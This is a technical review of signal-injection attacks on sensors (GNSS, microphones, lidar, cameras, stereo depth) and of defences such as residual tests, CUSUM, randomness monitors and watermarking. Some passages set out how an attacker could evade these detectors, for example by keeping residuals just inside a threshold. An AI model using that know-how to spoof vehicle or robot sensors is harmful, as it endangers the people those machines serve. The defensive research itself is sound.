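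A second service, the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), will also protect the timing by encrypting part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. Without the key, an attacker cannot generate this part in advance. On 16 September 2026, five satellites transmitted the encrypted part for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to calculate their positions, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*. The Norwegian test took place at an annual event where the authorities jam and spoof navigation signals. SAS is not yet available for general use, and its formal validation is due in 2027.

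ESA expects the two services together to let receivers reject "a wide range of spoofing attacks". But encryption cannot stop an attacker from capturing the genuine signals and retransmitting them late. To detect the delay, a receiver needs another source of information, such as an accurate independent clock or a motion sensor whose readings it can compare with the reported position.

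## Checking recordings for traces of injection

A lidar can mark its pulses, but a microphone or camera records whatever sound or light arrives, and the defender often has only the finished recording. Checking thousands of recorded values together may reveal an injection that no single value would, because genuine sounds and scenes have regularities that an injected signal can break.

Checking for a trace is more reliable when the trace is part of what deceives the sensor, because removing it also weakens the attack. If the trace is only a by-product of the attacker's equipment, better equipment can remove it without weakening the attack.

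### What ultrasonic commands leave behind

When a microphone's amplifier turns ultrasound into speech, it also produces the distorted copy of the voice from the earlier formula, (k₂A²/2)w(t)². This copy contains something that real speech lacks. Take a voice that is a single tone, with a loudness a that changes from syllable to syllable, so that w = a sin(2πft). Then

w² = a²/2 − (a²/2) cos(4πft).

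The cosine is the overtone described earlier. The a²/2 term before it follows the loudness of the speech, which rises and falls only a few times a second. People produce almost no sound below about 50 Hz, so energy there that varies in time with the words suggests a squared signal.

Roy and colleagues developed a detector for this kind of residue in 2018. They also extended the attack's range by splitting the voice's frequencies among several ultrasonic transmitters, as *Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege* (2024) describes.

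An attacker can weaken the slow residue by modulating the carrier less, but this also weakens the voice. In the formula, the residue's strength relative to the voice is a/4, or 25% when the voice modulates the carrier fully. At a tenth of that modulation, the ratio falls to 2.5% and the voice becomes ten times weaker. To restore the voice, the attacker must transmit ten times the power or move in to roughly a third of the distance.

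The attacker could instead distort the voice in advance so that the squaring cancels the residue. This would work perfectly only if the ultrasonic loudspeaker reproduced the altered wave faithfully and the amplifier followed the square law exactly. A real amplifier's higher-order terms would still leave residues of their own. Sometimes the defender's own device removes the slow residue because it filters out rumble before saving the recording.

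Other traces are probably easier to remove. *DolphinAttack* (2017), an early paper on inaudible commands, found that between 500 and 1,000 Hz, commands recovered from ultrasound differed from ordinary recordings of the same speech. An attacker with an identical phone could measure the difference and adjust those frequencies beforehand, and the command would still be recognisable. The microphone's low-pass filter removes the strongest evidence, the ultrasonic carrier, before the signal is recorded, so *DolphinAttack* also proposes a circuit ahead of the filter that detects the carrier and cancels the command.

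Some later detectors look for a tone that stays at one frequency throughout the recording, which appears as a straight line on a chart of frequency against time. *SUAD* (2025) argues that such detectors can only warn the user or take a step such as disabling the voice function, which an attacker could exploit to shut that function down at will. It proposes emitting ultrasound that corrupts the attacker's command inside the microphone. This defense has to work without information about when the command starts or which carrier it uses.

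Ultrasound also fades faster than speech as it travels, and *Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege* describes detectors that use this difference. A device with two microphones could compare how loud the command is at each. This trace is much harder to remove, because an attack at a frequency that fades like speech would be audible.

None of these checks covers every way of injecting a signal into a microphone. Radio signals that depend on the same squaring should leave a similar low-frequency trace, but a laser aimed at the diaphragm does not need the squaring and may leave no such trace.

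### Light that passes through a solid car

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) showed that lidar object detectors did not account for the fact that a car hides what is behind it. A real car a few metres ahead produces about 2,000 points, but 60 false ones could be enough to make a detector report a car there. The detectors had learned from distant and half-hidden cars, which have few points, so they also reported a car from equally few points nearby in plain view. Sun and colleagues exploited this without any knowledge of the detectors, and fooled three types around 80% of the time on about 15,000 scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset.

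Their defence, CARLO, checks each box that the detector draws around a supposed car. One test divides the box into cubes with 25-centimetre sides and calculates

f = cubes that laser light passed through / all cubes in the box.

The test measures f, the fraction of a detected car's box that light passes through. A real car's body blocks light, so f is low. A false car made of sparse points leaves most of the box open to light, which makes f high. The two ranges of f did not overlap in the training data, but the test took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle.

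A faster test counts points within the cone of directions that the box covers:

g = points behind the box / all points in the cone.

If 2,000 pulses go towards a real car, perhaps 1,800 return from its body and 200 from behind it, through the windows or past the edges, so g is 0.1. If the car is fake and has 60 points, the other 1,940 pulses return from the road and buildings behind it, and g is 0.97. This test takes 5 milliseconds, but points on the ground make real and fake cars harder to distinguish. CARLO therefore runs it on every box and uses the slower test only when the result is unclear, which brings the average time to 8.5 milliseconds.

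CARLO cut the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. Even with 200 false points, the most that Sun and colleagues could inject reliably, the success rate fell from over 95% to below 9.5%. CARLO detected about 95% of the false cars, and at least 99.5% of the boxes it flagged were false. The rest were real vehicles at least 40 metres away.

The last figure would be worse on the road, because attacks were common in the test. If each test scene contained one false car, 0.5% means one real vehicle removed in roughly 200 scenes. A lidar that scans ten times a second would record 200 scenes every 20 seconds.

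Sun and colleagues also tested CARLO against an attacker who knew how both CARLO and the detector worked. The attacker tried to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less open space, but CARLO still stopped the attack. However, the attacker had at most 200 false points and could adjust them only as a group.

Sun and colleagues describe the occlusion rules as very hard to break, but CARLO mostly detects a shortage of points, and attackers have since injected thousands of them. A strong false pulse replaces the real echo from its direction, so a dense false car hides the road behind it much as a real car would. It would probably pass both of CARLO's tests. The extra points would also make it more convincing to the object detector, so removing this trace strengthens the attack. Random firing times help because they scatter the false points.

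### Objects that appear from nowhere

A real car usually comes into view at a distance or from behind something, while a false one may appear in the middle of an empty road. ADoPT, a 2023 defence, estimates how points move from one lidar scan to the next and looks for clusters that are inconsistent with earlier scans. An attacker could introduce the false car far away and bring it closer smoothly, but would then have to keep aiming accurately at a moving lidar for longer. Once a false object has been present for several scans, it is consistent with those scans.

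Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, found that detectors that combine several scans do not make this check on their own. *ATLAS* is a benchmark that adds simulated attacks to 195 recorded drives from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The simulated attacker knows nothing about the detector. Some attacks insert recordings of real cars, with 100 to 1,000 points each, 15 to 20 metres ahead for 3.2 seconds at a time. Others remove 90% to 100% of the points from a sector around a real car.

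The table gives results for five of the nine detectors, using the densest false cars at a fixed place on the road and the widest erased sector, 60 degrees. The clean score is the detector's accuracy without an attack, out of 100.

| Detector | Scans combined | Clean score | False cars accepted | Erased cars missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (also uses cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
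| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Detectors that did better on clean data tended to find more of the erased cars but also to accept more of the false ones. Sun and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that their attack became more successful as a detector's training progressed. The percentages for false cars may be too low, because *ATLAS* counts one as accepted only if the detector's box overlaps the intended box by at least 70%, and a vehicle might also brake for a less accurate box. Raising the confidence needed for a detection would not remove the problem, since most detectors gave at least a fifth of the false cars a confidence above 0.7.

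Using earlier scans helped less than the number of scans suggests. For CenterPoint-4f, erasing a car from only the newest scan, with a 40-degree sector, raised the miss rate to about 47%. Erasing the car from all four scans raised it to about 90%. The rate fell to about 15% once the newest scan was clean again, even though the other three were still under attack. The detector evidently relies mainly on the newest scan and uses the older ones to refine the result, so it cannot replace a separate check over time.

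Zhang and colleagues blame the false detections on a common training method, copying cars from one scene and pasting them into another. The pasted cars can break the rules of occlusion, so the detector learns to accept objects that could not be there. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They added a memory module to one detector and found that it missed slightly fewer erased cars but accepted more false ones in five of the six versions of the attack. A direct test would train the same detector with and without pasted cars. *ATLAS* also does not test CARLO or ADoPT, so it measures the detectors' weakness but not how much these checks would reduce it.

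Erasing a car also leaves a trace. A wide sector with no points from the road, walls or vehicles is unusual, and a simple program could report it. The program could not recover the erased car, but the vehicle could slow down in response.

### Phantoms behind a mirror

The phantom car that a roadside mirror creates has a natural shape and moves consistently, so checks designed for laser attacks have little to detect. *MirrorGuard* tested simplified versions of three such checks on 191 phantoms from recordings of real mirrors. The versions of CARLO and ADoPT flagged none of the phantoms when the bounding box fitted tightly. The version of Shadow-Catcher, which looks for the empty region that a solid object should leave behind it, flagged 68% of the phantoms at one setting, but it also flagged every real car in a simulated comparison.

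Different attacks can change the same feature of a signal in opposite directions, so a detector built for one can fail on another. Spoofing lasers tend to be bright, so one earlier detector flags unusually bright echoes. Phantoms in a mirror are dark because the light loses strength at the mirror both on the way out and on the way back. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, the echo keeps ρ², or 64% when ρ is 80%. On the mirror recordings, a brightness score had an AUC of 0.13, far worse than guessing, while a darkness score reached 0.88.

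*MirrorGuard* uses both the darkness and the position of lidar points to decide which to remove. It looks for large, flat, nearly vertical surfaces in the point cloud and checks whether the line from the lidar to a more distant point crosses one of them. If the surface is opaque, no direct echo could have come from behind it. The program removes such points once they have persisted over several scans, provided they are dark enough or persistent enough to make up for being brighter. It does this before any object detector receives the point cloud. It needs no training, though it adjusts two thresholds to each new lidar.

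The tests used nine recordings of a car driving past a mirror at about 8 kilometres an hour, with three mirror angles and three sizes. *MirrorGuard* removed 96.3% of the phantom's points, and 98.3% of the points it removed belonged to the phantom. It wrongly deleted 483 of 22.9 million other points. In simulated drives with a complete self-driving system, the car stopped for the phantom in all 20 runs without the defence and in none with it. When another car followed, it hit the first car in all five runs without the defence and in none with it.

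In a further set of tests, the attacker knew every parameter. Brighter phantoms got past the darkness test more often. At twice the usual brightness, the program removed 89% of the points in the real recordings and 82% in simulation. A version without the darkness test still removed 89% of the points in the recordings when the phantom was 100 times as bright, because a phantom in a flat mirror always lies behind the mirror, however bright it is. An attacker could also make the mirror harder for the lidar to detect, but deleting 75% of the mirror's own points lowered the removal rate only to 89%.

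Because the program waits, points in the direction of a suspected mirror reach the driving software 0.73 seconds late, during which a car at 20 kilometres an hour travels about 4 metres. About 95% of the points in a scan are not delayed. In most cases, the phantom must also appear in at least four scans for the program to detect it. In simulation at 35 kilometres an hour, the program missed one phantom in five at two of the mirror angles because the phantom was visible in only three scans. The program does not cover curved mirrors, moving mirrors or mirrors that hide real objects. It still needs a dedicated test on glass buildings and wet roads, which produce harmless phantoms of the same kind.

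### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

High dynamic range (HDR) cameras often merge several exposures of different lengths so that both bright and dark areas are visible. This relies on the light staying the same across the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsed lamp at eight cameras to add different amounts of light to different exposures. The merged picture may then be darker than it would be without the lamp.

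The effect varied widely between cameras. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames lost at least 80% of their brightness compared with frames under a steady lamp of equal intensity. On a home security camera, 34% of frames lost that much, and the camera switched to its low-visibility mode in all ten trials, which it never did under steady or irregularly flashing light. Several other cameras produced brighter frames instead. On a camera without HDR, 27% to 30% of frames still lost at least half their brightness, so HDR merging cannot be the whole explanation. In a parked car with a commercial driver-assistance device, a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames.

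An injected pulse can leave a mismatch between exposures. Under constant light, a 16-millisecond exposure collects eight times as much light as a 2-millisecond one, and a pulse that falls mainly in the longer exposure changes this ratio. Domeke and colleagues propose a filter that compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference and excludes any that deviates too far. In 756 simulated night scenes, the filter rejected every corrupted exposure and no clean ones. The typical brightness error in the final picture fell from 60% to 13%.

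These perfect scores come from an easy version of the problem. Every scene had three exposures, the attack always affected only the longest, and nobody tried to evade the filter. The filter can reject at most one exposure, and an attacker who disturbed two might leave it with only one good exposure. To hide the trace completely, the attacker would have to make all three exposures agree by adding light in proportion to the length of each, as a steady lamp does. This would also remove the disagreement that causes the darkening, though the lamp could still dazzle the camera.

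The unoptimised filter took 109 milliseconds per picture, too slow for 30 frames a second. It also needs the separate exposures, which commercial cameras do not release, so manufacturers would have to build it in. Sudden headlights could make the filter reject a good exposure. Domeke and colleagues did not test any existing defence against their attack. They suggested varying the timing of the exposures at random, as some lidars do with their pulses, but did not try it.

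### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera estimates distance from two pictures taken side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in them, and the shift is larger for closer objects. If F is the focal length in pixels, b the distance between the lenses and p the shift in pixels, the distance is

Z = Fb / p.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, a shift of 12 pixels means a distance of 10 metres. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels, which correspond to 15 and 7.5 metres, match almost as well.

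Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to control the distance the camera reports. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, a pattern could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a test with a real vehicle, half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving system. A pattern projected onto a car changes the scene rather than the sensor's wiring, but it still produces a false depth map.

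An earlier study, *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025), found such patterns less dangerous. It reported that simply repeated textures misled stereo systems when added to image files but did poorly as physical patches. *Illusion of Depth* attributes its control to how cameras sample pixels and to their calibration, so the details of the pattern matter.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found leading existing defences ineffective. For matching algorithms, their own defence uses the similarity scores calculated for each possible shift. An ordinary surface should have one clear best match, while a repeating pattern has several that are nearly equal, so the software can recognise the ambiguity and suppress the wrong depth. For neural networks, they changed the models themselves. They tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple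 visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

An attacker would find it hard to remove this trace, because the false distance depends on the nearly equal matches. Ordinary fences also produce such matches, so an alarm that treated every fence as an attack would be useless. Marking the distance as uncertain would be correct whether the cause is an attack or a fence.

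Cleaning up the picture first is a weaker approach. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a stereo camera with a scratched glass cover over one lens and found that the clean second lens did not prevent a false distance. In daytime tests of the scratch attack, two defences left roughly 30% to 45% of the error. At night, objects appeared 32% too close, and a standard method for increasing contrast raised this to 38%.

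Some traces of injection in depth data disappear when the attacker knows the camera's exact optical parameters. The detector in *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* compares the geometry of a new view with that of a stored one. It recognised forged depth almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.997, when the attacker had only estimated the parameters. When the attacker had the exact values, the AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.61, close to guessing, and the attack was no less effective. A retrained detector could still use a small misalignment between the two views. The attacker inserted the depth in software, but an attacker with a projector or laser could also learn a camera's parameters by buying the same model.

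### Training a model to resist perturbations

A defender can also leave the recording as it is and change the model that interprets it. In adversarial training, the model practises on inputs that an attack program has altered to cause as many mistakes as possible. If x is an input, y the right answer, θ the model's weights and L the error, the aim is to find

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

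The inner part searches for the worst change δ up to a size ε, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes. A variant called TRADES measures the error on clean inputs separately and adds a penalty when the model's answer changes under attack. This lets the designer choose how much accuracy on clean inputs to give up.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes applied both methods to their Wi-Fi sensing networks. The three datasets, all recorded indoors, have only 546 to 3,977 training examples each. During training, δ could have up to 1% of the energy of the genuine signal. The program searched for δ in 20 steps from each of five starting points, which can add 100 calculations per batch of data.

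Adversarial training raised the average accuracy of both large and small networks against an attacker who knew the whole network, while reducing accuracy on clean data only moderately. Small networks, with 29,000 to 82,000 adjustable weights, did about as well as large ones on clean data but resisted attacks much less well. This is a problem for routers and other small devices, which may have to run small networks.

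The training limits a perturbation's energy, but this limit poorly describes what a transmitter can do. A real attacker may be unable to change each value separately, as the earlier results with physical restrictions suggest, but could easily exceed 1% of the signal's energy by standing close to the receiver. It would make more sense for the training to search only among changes that a radio could cause and to allow larger ones. That might also reduce accuracy less, since the network would not be trained on impossible signals.

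Sun and colleagues tried something similar with lidar. They added two sparse false cars, each with 60 points, to every training scene and retrained two detectors. The attack's success rate fell only from 84% to 70% on one detector and from 88% to 80% on the other. Both detectors' accuracy on hard-to-see real cars dropped by over 10%. A sparse false car looks much like a half-hidden real one, so the detectors could not learn to reject the false cars without also missing some real ones.

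Giving the model more informative input worked much better than giving it more examples. Sun and colleagues built a detector that first processes the points as seen from the lidar's position, which makes it obvious whether anything stands in front of a sparse car. It then passes a score for each point to the usual three-dimensional stage. This cut the attack's average success rate to 2.3% without reducing normal accuracy, and they report that it also resisted attackers who knew the design. They tested it against the same sparse false cars, so it might still accept a dense one as real.

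## Predicting readings and testing the differences

A recording may contain no trace of injection and still describe something that cannot have happened. Suppose a heater warms a room by 0.15°C a minute, and the room loses 1% of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures each minute. If it is 19°C inside and 9°C outside, the thermometer's next reading should be about

19 + 0.15 − 0.01 × (19 − 9) = 19.05°C.

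If an injected signal adds 3°C, the thermometer reports 22.05°C instead, and this heater could not have warmed the room so quickly.

If ŷ is the predicted value of a reading y, the residual is

r = y − ŷ,

which is 3°C here. Akowuah and Kong use the term "physical invariant" for the kind of rule behind such a prediction, a property that a system always has because its state follows physical laws.

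A machine with several moving parts needs several such equations. For a vehicle moving in a straight line, with a prediction every 0.1 seconds, the new position is the old one plus 0.1 times the speed, and the new speed is the old one plus 0.1 times the acceleration. Engineers collect the equations in matrices:

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k, and ŷ_k = C x_k.

Here x is the machine's state (such as its position and speed), u is the command the controller sent, and C picks out the quantities the sensors measure. The command gives the defender information that the reading does not contain.

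### Testing one residual or many

Even without an attack, noise and small model errors keep the residual from being exactly zero. If σ is its standard deviation under these normal conditions, the earlier single-reading test, with a 1% false alarm rate, raises an alarm when the residual is more than 2.58σ from zero.

The chi-squared test, which PyCRA applies to successive samples from one sensor, can also combine several sensors. If their residuals are independent, it adds up

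g = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² + …

and compares g with a threshold, which is 9.21 for two sensors and a false alarm rate of 1%. Two residuals of 2.3σ would each pass a separate test, but together they give g = 10.6 and raise an alarm. If the residuals tend to rise and fall together, the test uses their covariance matrix Σ to allow for this, and g becomes rᵀΣ⁻¹r.

A small, persistent perturbation is easier to find by adding up evidence over time. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, starts at S = 0 and after each reading computes

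S = max(0, S + r/σ − 0.5).

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, here 5. Without an attack, subtracting 0.5 repeatedly pulls S back to zero. If an injected signal adds a steady 1σ to the residual, S rises by 0.5 per reading on average and reaches 5 after about ten readings. The single-reading test has only about a 6% chance of detecting the same bias on each reading, so it takes 17 readings on average.

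The table compares the two tests for normally distributed, independent residuals:

| Steady bias in the residual | Readings flagged by the single-reading test | Average wait for its first alarm | Average wait for a CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100 readings | About 940 readings |
| 0.25σ | 1.2% | 81 | About 140 |
| 0.5σ | 2.0% | 50 | 38 |
| 1σ | 5.8% | 17 | 10 |
| 2σ | 28% | 3.5 | 4 |
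| 3σ | 66% | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The comparison understates CUSUM's advantage because CUSUM also raises far fewer false alarms. A single-reading test that looks only for increases, adjusted to raise false alarms as rarely as CUSUM, would need about 52 readings to catch the 1σ bias. This CUSUM test also looks only for increases, so a defender needs a second sum to detect decreases, and adding it roughly doubles the false alarms.

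At a bias of 0.5σ, the subtraction cancels the average increase, and S reaches 5 only through noise. With a smaller bias, S keeps falling back to zero. The defender can subtract less than 0.5 to catch such a bias, but then needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms rare and must wait longer for detection.

### When the prediction follows the attack

These figures assume that the prediction stays correct during the attack. In practice, a model left to itself drifts away from the truth. The room's model, for example, doesn't know that someone has opened a window. Most systems therefore use a state estimator such as a Kalman filter, which corrects the estimated state x̂ after every reading:

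x̂_{k+1} = A x̂_k + B u_k + L r_k.

The gain L decides how far the estimate moves towards the reading. This correction also makes the estimate follow a false reading. With L = 0.2, an injection of 3°C gives a residual of 3°C at first, then 2.4, then 1.9. In the long run, the share of a constant injection that remains in the residual is

(1 − a) / (1 − a + L),

where a is the share of a temperature difference that the room keeps from one minute to the next, here 0.99. The result is about 5%, so the residual settles at 0.14°C while the estimated temperature is almost 3°C too high.

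The residuals from a small attack may shrink too quickly for CUSUM to detect it. A 1σ injection produces average residuals of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.52σ, which then fall below 0.5σ. Ignoring noise, S peaks at just under 1, below the threshold of 5.

A lower gain preserves more of the evidence. With L = 0.01, half of the injection stays in the residual. However, the estimator then takes longer to correct its own errors, and an open window could look like an attack for much longer.

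### Control invariants and SAVIOR

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) partly avoided this problem in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* by letting the prediction run without corrections for a few seconds at a time. They tested this on drones and ground vehicles. They call their equations control invariants because they describe the vehicle and its control software together. All four-rotor drones can share one set of equations, and a program finds the coefficients for each drone from recorded flights. For one drone, about five flights were enough.

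During a mission, the detector averages the squared difference between the measured and predicted values over a window of 0.5 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the vehicle. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. At the end of each window, it resets the sum and restarts the model from the measured state.

Choi and colleagues tested their detector on 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, including four real vehicles. For each combination, it raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions and caught every attack in another 20, in 0.2 seconds on average. It added less than 2.3% to the running time of the control software. Wind below 25 metres a second, which is storm force, had little effect on the error.

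These results are weaker than they sound. A detector that raised a false alarm in one mission out of 70 would have about a 4% chance of completing 220 missions without one. The researchers also simulated the attacks in software, and many of the false values were very large. One series of attacks replaced a drone's roll angle (its sideways tilt) with random values, which ranged up to 36 degrees in each direction in even the smallest attack. The alarm threshold for the same drone was 91, apparently in squared degrees, so a steady error of 9 degrees would not trigger the alarm. The restart at the end of each window would then build the false angle into the next prediction.

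*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) changed both the model and the test. Choi's equations are linear, but a drone's motion is not, since the sideways force from its rotors depends on the sine of its tilt. SAVIOR uses 12 nonlinear equations from standard physics and learns only quantities such as the drone's mass and the thrust of its rotors. It predicts the readings with an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear equations. It also replaces the fixed window with CUSUM, so an attacker cannot benefit from regular resets.

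Quinonez and colleagues tested SAVIOR on an Intel drone, in a drone simulator and on a model car. In one example, the alarm came 0.2 seconds after false GPS positions began. In another, it came 0.1 seconds after an attack shifted the car's measured distance from its lane by half a metre. They also compared SAVIOR with a linear model and a three-second window. SAVIOR predicted sharp manoeuvres more accurately and detected false gyroscope readings sooner. As in the earlier study, software inserted the false data, so neither study shows how the detectors respond to the less tidy perturbations that sound or radio waves cause.

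SAVIOR's version of CUSUM adds the size of each residual regardless of its sign:

S = max(0, S + |r| − b).

This helps against sound that makes a gyroscope's reading oscillate, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel, but it is less sensitive to a small steady bias. Noise alone gives an average |r| of 0.80σ, so b must be larger than that. A bias of 1σ raises the average only to 1.17σ, and a bias of 0.5σ only to 0.90σ. A defender who expects both kinds of attack could run both versions.

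The prediction also needs at least one trustworthy source. Quinonez and colleagues exclude an attacker who can falsify every sensor and actuator signal, because such an attacker could make them all agree.

### Attacks that stay inside the noise

An attacker who knows the model and the test can choose readings that never raise an alarm. Against SAVIOR's test with threshold τ, the largest false reading that passes is

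y = ŷ ± (τ + b − S).

The first such reading takes S exactly to τ. After that, every residual can be b, because the test adds the residual and subtracts b, so S stays at τ. CUSUM therefore limits how fast the attacker can do harm but not how long the attack can last.

For the room, a signed CUSUM test that subtracts 0.5σ lets this attacker hold the residual at 0.5σ. If σ is 0.1°C, that is 0.05°C. The error in the estimated temperature then settles at

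L r / (1 − a) = 0.2 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 1°C.

The single-reading test would let the attacker hold the residual at almost 2.58σ, making the temperature estimate wrong by about 5°C. A thermostat that relied on this estimate would keep the room about 5°C away from the set temperature.

Heat loss limits the damage in the room by gradually removing errors from the estimate, but errors in a position estimate can keep growing. If a vehicle estimates its position from GPS readings with σ = 1 metre, using the same gain and test, each reading can add 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 metres to the error. At ten readings a second, the vehicle could be 60 metres off course after a minute. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, derive general formulas for this error. It approaches a limit if the machine's own dynamics make errors fade, but can grow without limit if the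 machine is unstable without control.

Defenders can therefore measure how far an attacker can push the machine without raising an alarm, which is a better measure than the share of attacks detected. Quinonez and colleagues evaluated SAVIOR this way and report that it limited the damage better than earlier methods, under which an attacker could crash a drone unnoticed. They argue that no detector of this kind can be perfect, since a drone with a perfect model would not need sensors. *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2020) also describes attacks that such detectors failed to catch, some of which made vehicles crash or miss their targets.

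The calculation probably overstates what an attacker can do with sound or radio waves. To hold the residual at exactly 0.5σ, the attacker must know the noise in each reading and cancel it. Malware that rewrites the data can do this, but an injected signal adds to noise that the attacker cannot measure. With a steady 0.5σ bias on top of ordinary noise, CUSUM raises an alarm after 38 readings on average.

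An outside attacker can still correct a rough injection by observing its effects. Tu, Rampazzi and Hei (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks*, assumed an attacker who can't see the sensor's output or know the exact perturbation. Their program tracked how the machine moved and adjusted the injected signal in real time, which let them steer devices including a self-balancing scooter. But the machine's movement does not reveal the noise in each reading or the current value of S, so staying hidden from a well-adjusted residual test is harder, and their attack did not have to do it.

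### Testing whether residuals look random

Bonczek and colleagues' monitor checks whether residuals are random. Without an attack, residuals should be positive and negative about equally often and follow no pattern. An attacker who pushes a vehicle in one direction tends to disrupt this randomness, even if every residual is small. The monitor applies two tests to the most recent residuals.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks for symmetry. It ranks the residuals by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative ones separately. For residuals of 0.5, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.8, the ranks are 2, 4, 1 and 3, so the positive sum is 9 and the negative sum is 1. With 100 residuals, each sum should be about 2,525. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test raises an alarm if either sum is below 1,955 or above 3,095.

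The second test counts runs, which are unbroken sequences of rises or falls from one residual to the next. A random series of 100 residuals has about 66 runs. If an attacker's residuals repeatedly rise three times and then fall once, they form only about 50 runs, almost four standard deviations below the expected number.

Bonczek and colleagues simulated two attacks on the speed sensor of a ground robot. The first shifted the residuals slightly to one side and reduced their spread. The second used the pattern of three rises and a fall. They adjusted every test to a false alarm rate of about 5%:

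| Test | Alarm rate, no attack | One-sided attack | Patterned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank | 3.9% | 99.8% | 3.8% |
| Runs | 4.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Single-reading | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| CUSUM with \|r\| | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

The older tests raised alarms no more often under attack than in normal operation. In an experiment with a real robot, both attacks falsified the robot's heading and sent it into a forbidden area without raising the alarm rate of the single-reading test. The signed-rank test responded to the first attack and the runs test to the second.

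The researchers designed each attack to break one of the two rules, so the near-perfect scores mainly confirm that the tests work as intended. CUSUM was also at a disadvantage in the first attack because it was computed without the residuals' signs. A signed sum accumulates a steady one-sided shift if the shift is larger than the amount subtracted at each step.

An attacker who knows about the monitor can offset a few large positive residuals, which cause most of the damage, with many tiny negative ones. The signed-rank test limits this because large residuals have high ranks. For very long windows, at most 1 − √2/2, or 29%, of the residuals can be as large as the single-reading test allows. The tiny negative residuals make up the other 71%, and their ranks add up to half the total because 0.71² is about 0.5. With a window of 100 and a 5% false alarm rate, the maximum is 37%, so the monitor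 cuts the average push to roughly a third of what the single-reading test alone would allow. A longer window reduces the push further but takes longer to reveal an attack.

### Secret changes to commands

An attacker who records an hour of normal readings and plays them back can defeat all of these tests if the machine is doing the same thing as before. The replayed readings are real, so their residuals have the right size and look random. Physical watermarking addresses this by having the controller add a small secret change to every command and check that its effect appears in the readings. The changes vary over time, so an old recording won't show the effects of the current ones.

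Suppose the controller randomly makes each command slightly stronger or weaker, which moves the next reading up or down by 0.1σ. This is far too little to notice in one reading. But the controller knows the secret signs, w_k = +1 or −1, and can compute the average of

w_k r_k

over many readings, using a prediction that leaves out the secret change. With genuine readings, the average is about 0.1σ. With replayed readings, it is about zero, because the old data cannot depend on the new signs. To keep both the false alarm rate and the miss rate at 1%, the controller needs about 2,200 readings. A drone that takes 100 readings a second collects them in 22 seconds, but a thermometer that reports once a minute needs a day and a half.

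A stronger watermark works faster but makes control less precise, since the machine keeps responding to changes that serve no control purpose. At 0.2σ, about 540 readings are enough. If 90% of a disturbance remains from one reading to the next, the 0.1σ watermark makes the machine wander around its target with a standard deviation of 0.23σ. The 0.2σ watermark doubles this to 0.46σ, so it adds four times as much variance and four times as much to the average squared error, a common measure of control performance.

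Watermarking is poorly suited to detecting most signal injection. A perturbation usually adds to the true value, so the reading s + n + a still contains the machine's response to the secret change, and the check passes. Watermarking also doesn't force the true value to zero to reveal a, as sensor switching does. It can catch an injection that saturates the sensor, because the response then disappears from the readings. It is mainly useful against an attacker who replaces the data, but one who can watch the machine closely enough might measure the small movements and copy them into the false readings.

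### Noise as a fingerprint

A sensor's noise can also help authenticate it, because small manufacturing differences make each sensor's readings fluctuate differently. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) used these differences to identify 44 sensors. Of these, 21 were in water treatment and distribution plants built for research, and the other 23 were cheap ultrasonic distance sensors.

They recorded one reading a second, mostly while the water level was constant, so that nearly all the variation was noise. They computed eight features from each two-minute stretch, such as its average, its spread and the frequencies it contained. A classifier then identified which sensor of a given type had produced the data, and it was right 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the type. These figures are hard to compare because the best result came from choosing between only two radar sensors,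 while the classifier also reached almost 98% with 15 ultrasonic ones. The fingerprints of the plant's ultrasonic level sensors remained usable over six months.

Accuracy was 96.4% for a group of 20 ultrasonic sensors. At one check every two minutes, this would produce about 26 wrong identifications per sensor each day, which is too many if each one sets off an alarm. The method is also slower than a residual test because it has to collect two minutes of data first.

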